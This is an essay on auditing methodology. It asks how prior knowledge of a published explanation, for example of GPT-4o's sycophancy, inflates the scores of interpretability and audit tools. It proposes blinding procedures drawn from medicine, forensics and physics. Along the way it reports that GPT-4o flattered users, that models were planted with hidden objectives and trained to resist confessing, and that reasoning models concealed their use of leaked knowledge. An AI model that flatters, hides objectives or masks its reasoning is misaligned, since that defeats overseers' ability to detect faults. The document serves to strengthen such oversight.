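Auditors can estimate the rate of accidental matches by running the same tool on a matched control, a version of the model without the behaviour. Adebayo and colleagues did something similar with tools that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. They scored how closely each highlighted image resembled an ideal one in which only the spurious cue was highlighted, with 1 meaning identical. For dog-breed classifiers that relied on a text tag in the picture, the four tools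 scored between 0.71 and 0.88. For classifiers that did not rely on the tag, they scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on pictures that contained it. The simplest tool scored higher for the classifier that did not rely on the tag, at 0.76 against 0.71. Someone who already suspected the tag would have seen it highlighted in either case and felt sure of having found the flaw.

### Grading the finding

An informed auditor can word a finding the same way as the accepted answer. If a blind auditor writes that GPT-4o "seems to value the user's immediate approval too highly", a grader has to decide whether that counts as finding the thumbs-up signal, whereas an informed auditor's "a reward based on thumbs-up ratings" clearly matches. Yet both auditors may have seen the same behaviour and may have no evidence about how OpenAI trained the model. Their wording would still differ if the grader didn't know which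 auditors were informed.

Even partial knowledge helps an auditor more when several guesses are allowed. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor ten guesses but no list of the 14 behaviours. An auditor with the list could have named ten at random, without messaging the target, and been right 71% of the time (10/14), compared with 58.0% for the blind auditor using the best tool.

For real incidents, knowing the behaviour may be enough to guess the cause. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four case studies from an earlier paper, in which researchers explained strange model behaviour using a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because somebody had translated prompts in its training data into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour without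 giving the cause, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for their five best guesses. Both models were trained before the earlier paper came out.

Each model made ten attempts at each case. A judge model looked for the first guess that matched the published cause. In six of the eight combinations of model and case, the right cause was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts. The worst result was for Opus 4.5 on the Russian reply, where the right cause was among the first three guesses in six of ten attempts. None of these guesses required access to the model that had misbehaved.

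There were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so the curse of knowledge may have led them to include helpful details. Elsewhere in the paper, Karvonen and colleagues had a model describe each experiment without seeing its outcome, but they don't report doing so here. Still, if a model can name the cause after reading two sentences about the behaviour, an auditor with a tool has to do better than that before the tool deserves credit for discovering the cause.

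### Deciding what to publish

A researcher who tests a new tool on GPT-4o is likely to conclude that it works if it finds something about user feedback, and that it isn't ready yet if it doesn't. Knowing the answer lets the researcher sort the attempts this way before anyone else sees them.

Suppose a team tries four tools, each with a 30% chance of appearing to reveal the known cause. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%. If the team writes up only a tool that succeeded, readers will see one success in one attempt. This can happen without dishonesty, because the researchers may sincerely regard the other three as unfinished.

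AuditBench reported results for 13 configurations, including several that did worse than plain chat. On the models that had learned from invented documents and had milder training against confessing, its best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. Reporting only that result would have been accurate but very misleading, because no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group of targets.

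Published demonstrations had shown explanation tools exposing the spurious cues that image classifiers relied on, such as the snow behind a wolf, but studies of ordinary users had found that people struggled to detect errors with the same tools. Adebayo and colleagues suspected that a related kind of selection explained the contradiction. They point out that in many of the demonstrations, the researchers had known or suspected the cue beforehand. Their study tested whether that made the difference.

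### Separating the tool from the knowledge

To find out how much of a score comes from the tool, researchers need to compare four groups of auditors: blind and informed, each with and without the tool. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Tool uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind auditors | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Informed auditors | 80% | 84% | 4 points |

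Knowing the explanation adds 54 to 60 percentage points to the success rate here, while the tool adds 4 to 10. Informed auditors reach 84% with the tool and 80% without it, and blind auditors reach 30% with it and 20% without it. A team that tests only informed auditors with the tool will report a success rate of 84%, and readers can't tell from that figure how little the tool contributed.

Comparing informed auditors with and without the tool is better than reporting a single score, but it can still misstate how much the tool would help a blind auditor. In this table it understates the benefit, because informed auditors already succeed 80% of the time without the tool, which leaves little room to improve. It can also overstate the benefit if the tool works only for people who know what to look for. Suppose blind auditors scored 20% with or without the tool, while informed auditors rose from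 50% to 90% with it. A test using only informed auditors would show an uplift of 40 points, even though the tool doesn't help auditors find problems they don't already know about.

To produce this table from real data, researchers would have to take a public incident, find auditors who had not heard the explanation, and tell it to a random half of them. A literature search found no experiment that did this. The closest one dates from 2022 and used image classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. Some people saw only the classifier's predictions, while others also saw the output of one of three explanation tools.

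These were the median ratings for a classifier that did rely on a spurious cue, so a lower number is better:

| | Predictions only | TCAV | Highlighted pixels | Influential training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told about possible cues | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Told about possible cues | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Telling people about the cues made no difference when they saw only predictions. All three tools moved people from recommending the classifier to being undecided, but only people who had both the information and TCAV rejected it. With TCAV, recommendations fell by two points among informed users, twice the fall among uninformed users, who never rejected the classifier. A test on informed users alone would not have shown this difference.

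Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and the difference between 2 and 3 could come from a few people. Some of the difference may also reflect general caution, because seeing influential training images lowered the median rating of a sound classifier from 4 to 3 even among people who had not heard about the cues. An auditor of GPT-4o knows the answer, whereas the informed group knew only some cues that might matter and had to check whether any of them did. Other researchers have disputed how pessimistic to be about uninformed users. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation tools when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective.

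AuditBench compared language model audits with and without tools when the auditor was blind to the planted behaviour, and the best tool gave an uplift of 22.5 points. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test informed auditors, who could simply have stated the behaviour. Retrospective audits of public incidents tend to report only what an informed auditor found with a tool, and to omit results for an informed auditor without the tool and for a blind auditor with or without it.

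Karvonen and colleagues filled in two cells for behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, collects a model's replies to real user prompts, picks out odd ones, and edits the prompts to find which changes remove the oddity. For example, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

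The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it had one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. They scored it by how often it gave a higher probability to an edit that had worked than to one that hadn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over 1,294 proposed edits, none of the tools improved the score. The differences ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and all were compatible with zero. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results, as did an overnight attempt by another model to find better prompts and settings for each tool.

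The tools' outputs changed some of Claude's answers, for better and for worse. The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the odd behaviour, but Claude could already see those in the conversation. It needed to know whether one caused the other, and the tool that writes descriptions in ordinary language explicitly stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that had worked. Otherwise, readers had to infer the link themselves, which an auditor who knew the published explanation would have found easy.

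All three kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier studies. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The oddities in CHIVE depended on ordinary features of the prompt, so nothing in the activations looked out of place. This fits Sheshadri and colleagues' warning that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to audit.

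The experiment has limits. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. The tools could only read activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment that Claude was supposed to predict. Anyone with access to the model could also have tested an edit directly, without needing a prediction. The authors regard their test as a stand-in for harder questions that can't be checked directly, such as whether a model secretly realised that it was being tested.

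In a blog post about the work, also called *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), the researchers apply the lesson to system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. Anthropic often uses tools like these in its own system cards to explain why a model misbehaved. The researchers point out that most of those case studies don't include a comparison with someone who had only read the transcript. Without one, readers generally can't tell how much of the evidence came from the tool.

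The equivalent comparison for an audit of GPT-4o would be with someone who has read OpenAI's post of 2 May and a few sycophantic conversations but has no other access to the model.

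## What if the auditor is a language model that has read about the incident?

In many audits the auditor is itself a language model. Its training data, a huge collection of web text, may include OpenAI's post of 2 May and hundreds of articles about it, so the model may draw on the post even if researchers don't include it in the prompt. Researchers can ask a human auditor whether they followed the story, but a model's answer to the same question is much less reliable.

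### How the explanation gets in

A published explanation can reach an auditor model through its training data, live search, or the wording of the task. Training data matter most for famous incidents. Developers usually state a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model with a 2026 cutoff was probably trained on many accounts of the GPT-4o incident. A model with an earlier cutoff can still find those accounts if it has a search tool.

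The task can reveal part of the answer even if it never mentions flattery. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in tests where models "predict" events that have already happened. Suppose the question, written in 2021, is whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. Likewise, an auditor asked in 2026 to examine one particular GPT-4o update from April 2025 can infer that something went wrong with it.

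A date alone can sometimes bias a model's judgment. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave 15 models monthly economic data and asked them to predict the direction of the market. Adding the date made many of the models' predictions more pessimistic for months during well-known crises. When Jia put a false date on the data, the pessimism tended to follow the false date. All six of the newest models showed both effects, while none of the three models from 2024 that Jia could measure did. The label "GPT-4o, April 2025" might similarly prime an auditor for sycophancy before it sends its first message. Researchers could check by giving the auditor a different version of GPT-4o under that label and seeing whether the auditor still reports sycophancy.

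The grader may have been trained on the same reports, and could fill the gaps in a vague finding with details from them. The April version of GPT-4o can't have been trained on reports of its own failure, because OpenAI finished training it before they were published, but later models could have been. If a chatbot released in 2026 tells an auditor that it tends to flatter people, the claim may come from news stories about GPT-4o.

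### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy is to tell the auditor to ignore anything it has read about the incident. Fischhoff's students could not follow such an instruction, and language models are not much better at it.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so all nine models could have learned the answers in training. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, so none of the models could have. Each model answered with a probability, scored by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

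Without any instruction, the models did far better on the old questions than on the new ones. The researchers then told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, a date before any of the questions had resolved. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done as badly on the old questions as on the new ones, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and international affairs, perhaps because models read so much about elections and wars that the outcomes are harder to suppress. A chatbot failure that made headlines around the world is probably more like an election than a company's quarterly figures, so its outcome may also be hard to suppress.

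Asking the models to reason step by step changed little once the instruction was in place. Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length. Their remaining gap was larger than that of the other six, at 0.086 against 0.064 when they answered directly and 0.097 against 0.067 when they reasoned first. Yet an automated check found no reference to later information in 98.8% of their written reasoning, compared with 98.2% for the other models, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that they were following the instruction. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to build a plausible argument towards an answer they have already learned, but they didn't test that explanation.

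The new questions might have been harder. To check, the researchers looked at the predictions human forecasters on Metaculus made in the first two weeks after each question opened. The humans scored almost the same on both sets, with 0.232 on the old questions and 0.243 on the new ones.

They also compared two models on the same questions, which had resolved in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's cutoff was September 2024, so it could not have learned the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff was later (the paper gives December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another), so it could have learned most of them. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither could know. The difference doesn't come only from remembered outcomes, because DeepSeek would also have read more background news from that autumn, but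 the instruction had ruled out using that news too.

### What carries over to audits

These models were forecasting, and nobody appears to have run the same experiment on auditors. It seems safe to assume that telling an auditor to forget what it has read about the incident won't make it blind, and that reasoning with no sign of that knowledge won't prove it followed the instruction. The 52% figure shouldn't be applied to auditors, because they use their memories differently from forecasters.

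Even a faint memory of what happened can improve a model's score on a yes-or-no forecast. Zhang and Stadie (2026) calculate the effect in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Temporal leakage is their term for information from after a chosen date reaching a test that is meant to use only earlier information. Suppose a model without any leaked information would give a 20% chance to something that in fact happened. Its Brier score, the squared error of the forecast, is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If a vague memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the score drops to (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which removes three quarters of the error. In general, a memory that pulls the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the error.

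An auditor has to name one cause out of many, and a vague memory that GPT-4o was "too nice" isn't enough to identify the thumbs-up signal. But that memory can still influence which prompts the auditor tries first. Unlike these forecasters, an auditor can also collect new evidence. If its memory leads it to a prompt that makes GPT-4o praise a terrible plan, the transcript is genuine, and the auditor can cite it without mentioning anything it had read. Leaked knowledge may therefore be harder to spot in an audit than in a forecast.

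Zhang and Stadie also expect leakage to help most when the outcome surprised people and the training data covered it well, which is true of most incidents anyone would want to audit. They tested this by training two copies of a model on the same invented news documents, except that one copy's documents stated how the events turned out. With 64 documents per question, that copy's Brier score was better by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

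### Leaks through search

Some researchers let a model search the web but limit the results to pages dated before a cutoff. Paleka and colleagues show how this fails. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Websites often update a page without changing its date, or surround an old article with new headlines.

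Other leaks come from how the search engine ranks pages. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although few people connected the date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology. The pages may really be old, but their ranking today reflects which ones later became interesting. Similarly, a search for "GPT-4o personality" limited to early April 2025 could bring up an obscure complaint about flattery.

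How much this matters depends on what one measures. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) reported on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They estimated that about 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. They had a language model flag suspicious results and checked 502 of its decisions by hand. When they removed every flagged result, the system's Brier score went from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a harsher test, they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags, and the score rose only to 0.1166. They concluded that leakage did not materially affect performance.

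The flagging model had missed 9 of the 25 leaks that the hand check found, so the first test left some leaks in place. But the system also did well on 64 prediction markets that were still open when it made its forecasts, where leaks were impossible. It scored 0.1002, against 0.1111 for the market prices, though the sample is too small to separate the two.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) got a much higher figure with a different measure in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. They split the model's written justification for each forecast into individual claims, estimated how much each claim had moved the forecast, and looked up when it had become public. On 827 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, claims that were too recent accounted for 16.7% to 18.5% of the total influence when the models used date-restricted search, and at most 0.6% without search. The two estimates are compatible,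 since a few leaked pages can supply much of an argument. Checking the date of every claim and discarding the late ones cut the figure to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

Alur and colleagues' reassuring conclusion concerns an average over many questions, where a few leaks make little difference, but an audit usually concerns one incident. If each search result has a 1.65% chance of leaking, independently of the others, an auditor that reads 50 results has a 56% chance (1 − 0.9835⁵⁰) of seeing at least one leak, and one copy of OpenAI's post contains the entire answer. The true chance is surely higher, because many pages about GPT-4o discuss its sycophancy. Removing search altogether is safer. If the auditor needs background reading, researchers can give it a fixed set of documents saved before the incident.

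### Finding out what a model remembers

Once the auditor can't search, the main worry is what it learned in training, and a developer's stated cutoff is a poor guide to that. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. A cutoff may describe only the first and largest stage of training, while later stages add newer material. A chatbot's system prompt can also contain recent news.

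A model's usable knowledge can also end before its stated cutoff. Jia found gaps of up to eight months in some models. Qian, Wang and colleagues' *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on dated American economic facts. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021, although Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023.

Researchers can measure a model's memory of an event with a recall probe, a question that gives the model no information from which to work out the answer. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day. They measured the probability the model assigned to each of three answers, "up", "down" and "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose by as much as 318% on news of a government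 loan, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999. For dates after its stated cutoff, it assigned almost all the probability to "unknown".

Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, so Jia asked the same question 20 times and counted the answers. Jia also checked whether the recalled answers were right more often than chance. For three small models they weren't, so the probe had measured only their tendency to guess.

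Probes should test whether the model answers correctly and ignore what it claims to know. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick the correct value of each economic fact from a short list, and separately asked whether it knew the value. It picked correctly 76% of the time but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. Among the facts it said it didn't know, it was right 61% of the time, compared with about 27% expected from guessing. Telling it to answer as if on a past date was enough to reduce its claims to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed. If a model auditor says it has never heard of the GPT-4o incident, that is therefore very weak evidence that it hasn't.

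A better probe might be to tell the model that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and ask which of four faults the update had, with sycophancy as one option. A model that picks sycophancy in 15 of 20 attempts may be recalling the incident, or it may be guessing, since many chatbots flatter people. Researchers can check by asking the same question about an update that OpenAI never withdrew. If the model picks sycophancy just as often, it is probably guessing. Researchers could use a second probe to ask about the cause. They need to repeat these tests for every incident they plan to use, because a model's training data may cover the flattery but not the goblins. They also have to run the probes in separate conversations so that the questions don't inform the auditor.

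A model that fails every probe may still know about the incident. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it said it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers had discussed a November visit beforehand, but the example shows how much an answer can depend on the wording of the question.

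### Measuring what the memory was worth

An auditor may remember an incident without the memory helping it much. Gao and colleagues tested whether memory helps with forecasts and found that Llama's reading of a news headline predicted share prices better when the model also had a strong memory of the date. An increase in recall of one standard deviation strengthened the link between the model's reading and the next day's price by about a third. The pattern vanished in data from after the model's training cutoff.

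Zhang and Stadie show that the simpler method of comparing scores on events before and after the cutoff can mislead. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did clearly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. Models' knowledge goes stale after training ends, and the resulting drop in scores looks just like the effect of leakage.

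One way to separate knowledge from memorised answers is to look for a sudden break at the model's cutoff, because memorised answers stop there while knowledge goes stale gradually. Zhang and Stadie found a break of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant break for three other leading models at their own cutoffs, though their test could have missed small ones. This method needs many events. The GPT-5.5 result used 399 questions within 90 days of the cutoff, and far fewer AI incidents have a published explanation.

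The other method, which suits audits better, is to use a second model that can't have seen the answers as a control. Researchers could have one auditor trained before a famous incident and one trained after it examine both the incident and a set of unpublished planted behaviours, which neither can have read about. These success rates are invented.

| | Famous incident | Planted behaviours |
|---|---|---|
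| New auditor | 75% | 50% |
| Old auditor | 20% | 30% |

The new auditor scores 20 points higher than the old one on the planted behaviours, presumably because it is a better auditor, and 55 points higher on the incident. The extra 35 points are an estimate of how much its memory of the incident helped. Subtracting them from its 75% score on the incident gives a leakage-adjusted score of 40%. This assumes that without any leak, the new auditor's advantage would have been the same on both kinds of problem.

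### Choosing auditors for a real incident

For an audit of the April 2025 update, researchers should start with an auditor released before 24 April 2025. As Paleka and colleagues note, a model's weights can't contain information from after its release unless the developer changes them later. The stated training cutoff isn't enough. OpenAI gives a cutoff of September 2024 for GPT-5 but released it in August 2025, and by then the later stages of training could have included examples drawn from the incident. The original DeepSeek-R1 is a safer choice because it came out in January 2025 and researchers can download its weights and run it offline.

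The researchers would then remove search, check the auditor's instructions for recent information, and probe its memory of the incident. They would repeat the audit with the same tools and budget, using a second auditor whose training cutoff falls well after the explanation. Both auditors would also examine the planted behaviours. If only the newer auditor finds that GPT-4o is sycophantic, but both do about equally well on the planted behaviours, the newer one was probably remembering the incident.

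The drawback is that older auditors are weaker. A success by DeepSeek-R1 would be good evidence for the method, but a failure might mean only that it couldn't use a good tool. Its results on the planted behaviours help to distinguish a weak auditor from a flawed method. If it fails on those as well, its failure on the incident is weak evidence against the method. Models built to exclude information from after a chosen date don't yet solve this problem. Those that Qian and colleagues tested were small, and scored close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs.

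A weak auditor also makes a bad control. Suppose the old auditor in the table had succeeded only 2% of the time on both kinds of problem. The full 25 points by which the new auditor did better on the incident than on the planted behaviours would then be counted as leakage. But the incident might be easier in a way that only a competent auditor can exploit. Zhang and Stadie saw this happen with forecasts. They found no significant leakage in one model when they used GPT-5 as the control, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers should therefore choose the most capable auditor that predates the incident, even if they could be more certain that an older one knew nothing about it.

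### Graders that know the answer

Using a model with a training cutoff that predates the incident doesn't help with the grader, which has to see the accepted answer to grade findings. Seeing that answer may make a vague finding look better than it is. A brief literature search found no 2026 study that tests model graders for hindsight bias, though one may exist.

The closest study is Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, a single-author preprint. Jhang gave models 90 short everyday situations and asked how likely a given outcome was. In another condition, Jhang told them that the outcome had occurred and instructed them to set that knowledge aside before answering. Four model set-ups, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rated the known outcome slightly too low, whereas people in Fischhoff's version of the task rated it too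 high. The models may have overcorrected. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave ratings 3.9 points higher without the instruction to set the outcome aside.

This looks better than Li and colleagues' result, perhaps because the outcome was in the prompt, where the model could see exactly what to ignore. But in another study, which Jhang cites, models comparing patients' medical histories did shift their judgements after learning the outcome (Matsuura and colleagues, 2026). Jhang's models were also estimating probabilities, which is quite different from deciding whether "values the user's immediate approval too highly" matches "a reward based on thumbs-up ratings".

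Studies of model graders have found related biases. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a grader that could use tools to check whether a database had moved correctly. After reading a false note, supposedly from an expert, that reported a problem, the grader confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but gave the work 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seeing a piece of work's earlier scores influenced graders, and neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced that influence in the case where the researchers tried them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that graders preferred answers labelled as recent or written by an expert, but rarely mentioned the labels when explaining their choices.

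An explanation signed by OpenAI is an expert label of the same sort, and a grader's written reasons may not show how much the label influenced its grade. Researchers could test for this with false endings like Fischhoff's. They would ask the grader to compare the same finding with the real explanation and, in a separate run, with an equally detailed false one, such as a fault in GPT-4o's memory feature. A grader that accepts the finding as a match both times is too lenient to score the audit.

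## How can auditors be blinded to a famous incident?

A grader has to see the accepted answer but doesn't need to know who produced a finding, with which tool, or from which version of the model. Researchers can hide these details by dividing the work among three people or models and controlling what each one learns.

### Dividing the work

Besides the auditor and the grader, a blinded audit needs a preparer, who chooses the incidents, obtains the model versions and writes the instructions.

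| | Knows | Should not know | The audit report should state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparer | The incidents, versions and explanations | Which tool the audit will test | How the preparer chose the incidents, and every instruction the auditor received |
| Auditor | The tool, the budget and the form of the answer | The incident, version, behaviour and cause | What the auditor had already read or, for a model, its release date and training cutoff |
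| Grader | The explanation and the text of the finding | The auditor, the tool and the version | The scoring rule, and whether the grader could guess where findings came from |

A preparer who knows that the tool reads activations may favour incidents that are likely to show up in activations. Small teams will find this hard to prevent because the people who built the tool are often the only ones available to choose the cases.

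The preparer also knows the answers, so they may unintentionally include hints in the instructions. To check for this, the preparer can show only the instructions to a few people who know nothing about the project and ask them to guess what is wrong with the model. If several of them say "flattery", the preparer should rewrite the instructions.

The wording of a finding can reveal which kind of tool produced it. For example, only a tool that reads activations could have produced "a feature labelled 'excessive praise' was active". Before grading, someone other than the preparer should rewrite each finding as a plain claim about the model's behaviour and its cause. The preparer knows the answer and may make a vague finding more specific without noticing. The grader then receives the rewritten findings in random order, including those from healthy versions.

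An audit report should list who was blind to what. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 200 clinical trials in which "double-blind" covered up to 18 different combinations of people.

### How much unblinded assessors distort a clinical trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a new treatment, and an assessor judges how each patient has done. An assessor who knows who got the treatment may see the improvement they hoped for. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) measured this in 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor had both judged the same outcome, such as whether a wound had healed.

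For each trial, the researchers calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessor's judgements and one from the unblinded assessor's. The odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the new treatment divided by the odds with the comparison treatment, so a lower ratio makes the new treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically find 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.51, making a modest benefit look large.

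This took very few biased judgements, since changing the verdict on 3% of the patients in the typical trial would have removed the difference. A grader can distort a comparison of audits in a similar way. Suppose auditors find the right cause in 30 of 100 audits with a new tool and in 25 of 100 without it. If the grader accepts three wrong findings from the tool group, the tool's measured uplift rises from 5 percentage points to 8, even though the grader got 197 of the 200 decisions right.

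The same problem occurs with rating scales. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect of treatment by 68% across 16 trials, though the confidence interval ran from 14% to 230%. The largest gap came from a trial of wrinkle fillers. Doctors who had treated the patients found a benefit of 1.57 standard deviations, while investigators who judged photographs without knowing the treatment found 0.47. Photographs may also show less than a face does, so blinding may not explain the whole gap.

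A later and much larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found no such effect. It compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not. Across 46 meta-analyses of outcomes that required an assessor's judgement, the average ratio between the two groups' estimated effects was 1.01, almost exactly no difference. The team, which included Hróbjartsson, wrote that blinding may matter less than people believe, or that the two kinds of trial may differ in other ways that hide its effect.

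Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor within one trial avoids that second problem, because both judge the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled three such studies, covering 83 trials, and found a ratio of 0.86 (confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92). That is probably a better estimate than 0.64 of how much an unblinded assessor distorts the result on average.

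Nobody has made the same comparison with people who grade audits. Deciding whether a vaguely worded finding matches the published cause seems at least as subjective as deciding whether a wound has healed. Removing tool names from a list of findings takes little effort, and researchers who skip this step can't easily correct for the bias afterwards. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a review of the practice, warns that its authors know of no analysis that can reliably do so.

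### Recording a judgement before learning the context

Forensic scientists have a problem closer to the auditor's, because a fingerprint examiner often knows what the police already believe. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* describes how the psychologist Itiel Dror proposed testing whether this knowledge affects examiners' decisions. Dave Charlton, who ran a police fingerprint laboratory, was sure that examiners would stand by their earlier decisions and urged Dror not to waste his time.

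*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes an experiment on five fingerprint experts. The researchers showed each expert a pair of prints that the same expert had declared a match about five years earlier. They didn't reveal this, and instead presented the prints as the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. According to The Psychologist, a British magazine, only one expert still called the prints a match, three said they didn't match, and one could not decide.

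Five people is a small sample, and examiners may sometimes change their minds about a difficult print even without a misleading story. But the result led to a larger body of research. *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) found that context influenced both trained specialists and novices, especially the novices. The context made specialists reluctant to declare a match. A grader who has heard that a tool is unreliable might likewise reject findings that deserve credit.

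Forensic scientists responded with a procedure called sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. Other case information comes later, and only if it is needed. The examiner may revise an earlier judgement, but the original stays on file, so others can see what changed and what the examiner had learned just before the change.

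An auditor can submit one finding before learning the model's name and another before learning what went wrong. This suits retrospective audits because the early findings are already on file when the auditor learns more. The auditor never has to disregard what they know, which Fischhoff's students could not do.

### Fixing the method before seeing the result

Physicists often know what number a theory predicts, and they may keep looking for errors until their measurement agrees with it. To prevent this, many use blind analysis, which hides or shifts the result until they have settled on a method.

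The muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab measured how quickly particles called muons wobble in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock slightly off its stated rate and kept the true setting secret. The physicists could look for faults and argue about corrections, but they could not tell whether their answer agreed with theory. They learned the setting in 2021, after agreeing on the analysis.

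A researcher comparing two versions of GPT-4o could do something similar. Suppose each version answers the same 200 prompts. For each pair of answers, a colleague randomly decides whether to swap the version labels. The researcher can then develop a measure of flattery, choose which layer's activations to examine and discard broken prompts without seeing which version comes out worse. The colleague restores the labels only when the method is final, so the researcher cannot keep trying layers until the April update looks worse.

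Swapping the labels once for the whole set would be much weaker, because the researcher would soon notice that "version A" flattered people more and guess that it was the April update.

Physicists also test themselves with false signals. In September 2010, a few people working on the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors secretly added a fake signal to the data. Their colleagues knew such a test was possible, but not that this signal was one. They analysed it for months and drafted a paper before learning the truth in March 2011. Researchers can test auditors in the same way by mixing planted behaviours into a set of real incidents, since an auditor can't have read about a fault that a preparer has just created.

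Blind analysis works best when researchers know what they want to measure. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has to read what the model writes, and swapping labels can't hide flattery in a conversation.

### How blind existing audits are

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective connected with reward hacking, and had four teams of researchers investigate it without knowing the objective. Three of the teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Blind auditors can therefore succeed, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams also all examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do with a different fault.

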